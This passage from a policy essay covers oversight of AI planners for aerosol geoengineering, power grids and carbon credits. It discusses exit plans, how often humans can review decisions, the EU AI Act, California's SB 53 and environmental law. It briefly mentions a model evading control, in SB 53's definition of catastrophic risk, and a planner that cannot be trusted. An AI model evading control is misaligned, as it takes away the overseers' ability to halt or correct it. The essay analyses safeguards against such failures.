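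An exit also needs money, aircraft and crews for decades after governments decide that the program was a mistake. Governments could require operators to set the money aside before the first release. The exit schedule should not depend on the AI planner, because distrust of the planner may be the reason for stopping. A fixed table of yearly releases, written and tested beforehand, would be cruder than the planner's schedule but easier to check.

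Someone must have the legal power to order all this, and the public should know who. A pause in further growth does little harm, so it can be easy to order, perhaps by any one of several officials. A larger body should decide whether to start the exit, and it should have a deadline for deciding. Neither the officials nor the larger body should depend on the program for income.

A named official offers little protection if the planner acts too often for anyone to follow. A planner like Quan's, which sets aerosols in seven bands every month, chooses 84 settings a year, few enough for a small team to question each one. Software that adjusts a power grid every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. People can set its limits and switch to a backup, but they can't meaningfully approve each action.

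### Which AI laws would reach a climate planner

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the closest existing version of these duties. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can override or halt them in a safe state. It also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires whoever uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

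Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas, such as employment, policing and critical infrastructure, but not climate or the environment. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. That probably includes software that protects a grid from failure, but it might not include software that only finds the cheapest mix of power stations. A system that plans aerosol injection fits none of the eight areas. Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses only within the existing areas, so covering such a system would probably require new legislation. Article 2 also exempts systems used only for scientific research or for military, defense or national security purposes, and a government could claim either exemption for an aerosol program.

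Laws on the most powerful general models apply indirectly to some planners. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of models with "systemic risk" to assess those risks and report serious incidents, which under Article 3 include serious harm to the environment. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

US states are increasingly regulating AI despite President Trump's warning not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or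 cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition would therefore not cover a drought caused by a plan that officials had approved.

| Planner | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that protects a power grid | Probably high-risk | Only if built on a covered model |
| Software that picks carbon credits | Not high-risk | Only if built on a covered model |
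| Small neural network that sets aerosol releases | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Agent built on a leading language model | Duties on the model's maker; others depend on its use | Duties on the model's maker |

Existing environmental law may apply more directly to an aerosol planner, because it covers the release regardless of what software designed it. Florida's ban would cover a plan written by AI, and a 1971 US law requires anyone modifying the weather to report it to the government. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues add that precaution is part of the due diligence international law requires of states. None of these rules requires an operator to disclose the planner's objective function or test what it omits, but a permit law could require both without defining AI.

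### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

People who want faster action point to the risks of waiting. *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French think tank Ifri, cites a UN forecast that warming could peak between 2.2 and 3.6°C this century. The Federation of American Scientists argues that, before anyone has studied it properly, bans could take away a tool that might save many lives. In carbon markets, slow approval can leave a good project without money for stoves or forest guards.

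For carbon credits, this argument depends on what buyers would otherwise have done. Suppose 16 of every 100 credits are real and each one lets a buyer emit a ton that it would otherwise have cut. The 100 credits then add 84 tons to the atmosphere. Even a rule that blocked half the projects at random would reduce that to 42 tons. If the buyers would have emitted the same amount anyway, the rule would instead lose 8 tons of real cuts. Present rules are therefore too weak where credits replace required emissions cuts, and delay does more harm where companies are simply donating money.

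The dispute over geoengineering is harder to settle, because one side sees outdoor research as preparation for a safer decision and the other as a step towards deployment. Their positions partly overlap, since Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would leave ordinary atmospheric and climate research unrestricted, and the Centre for Future Generations considers independent monitoring useful whatever position a country takes. Governments could start funding this monitoring now.

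Governments should be careful about who builds the measurement tools for solar geoengineering. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir et al. (2026) argue that engineered particles can help develop the tools that any decision would need. One co-author, Amyad Spector, is a founder of Stardust, which develops such particles and technology to monitor them. The proposal may be technically sound, but a government that bought both the particles and the monitoring technology from the same company would repeat the carbon market's mistake of letting the seller choose who measures the product.
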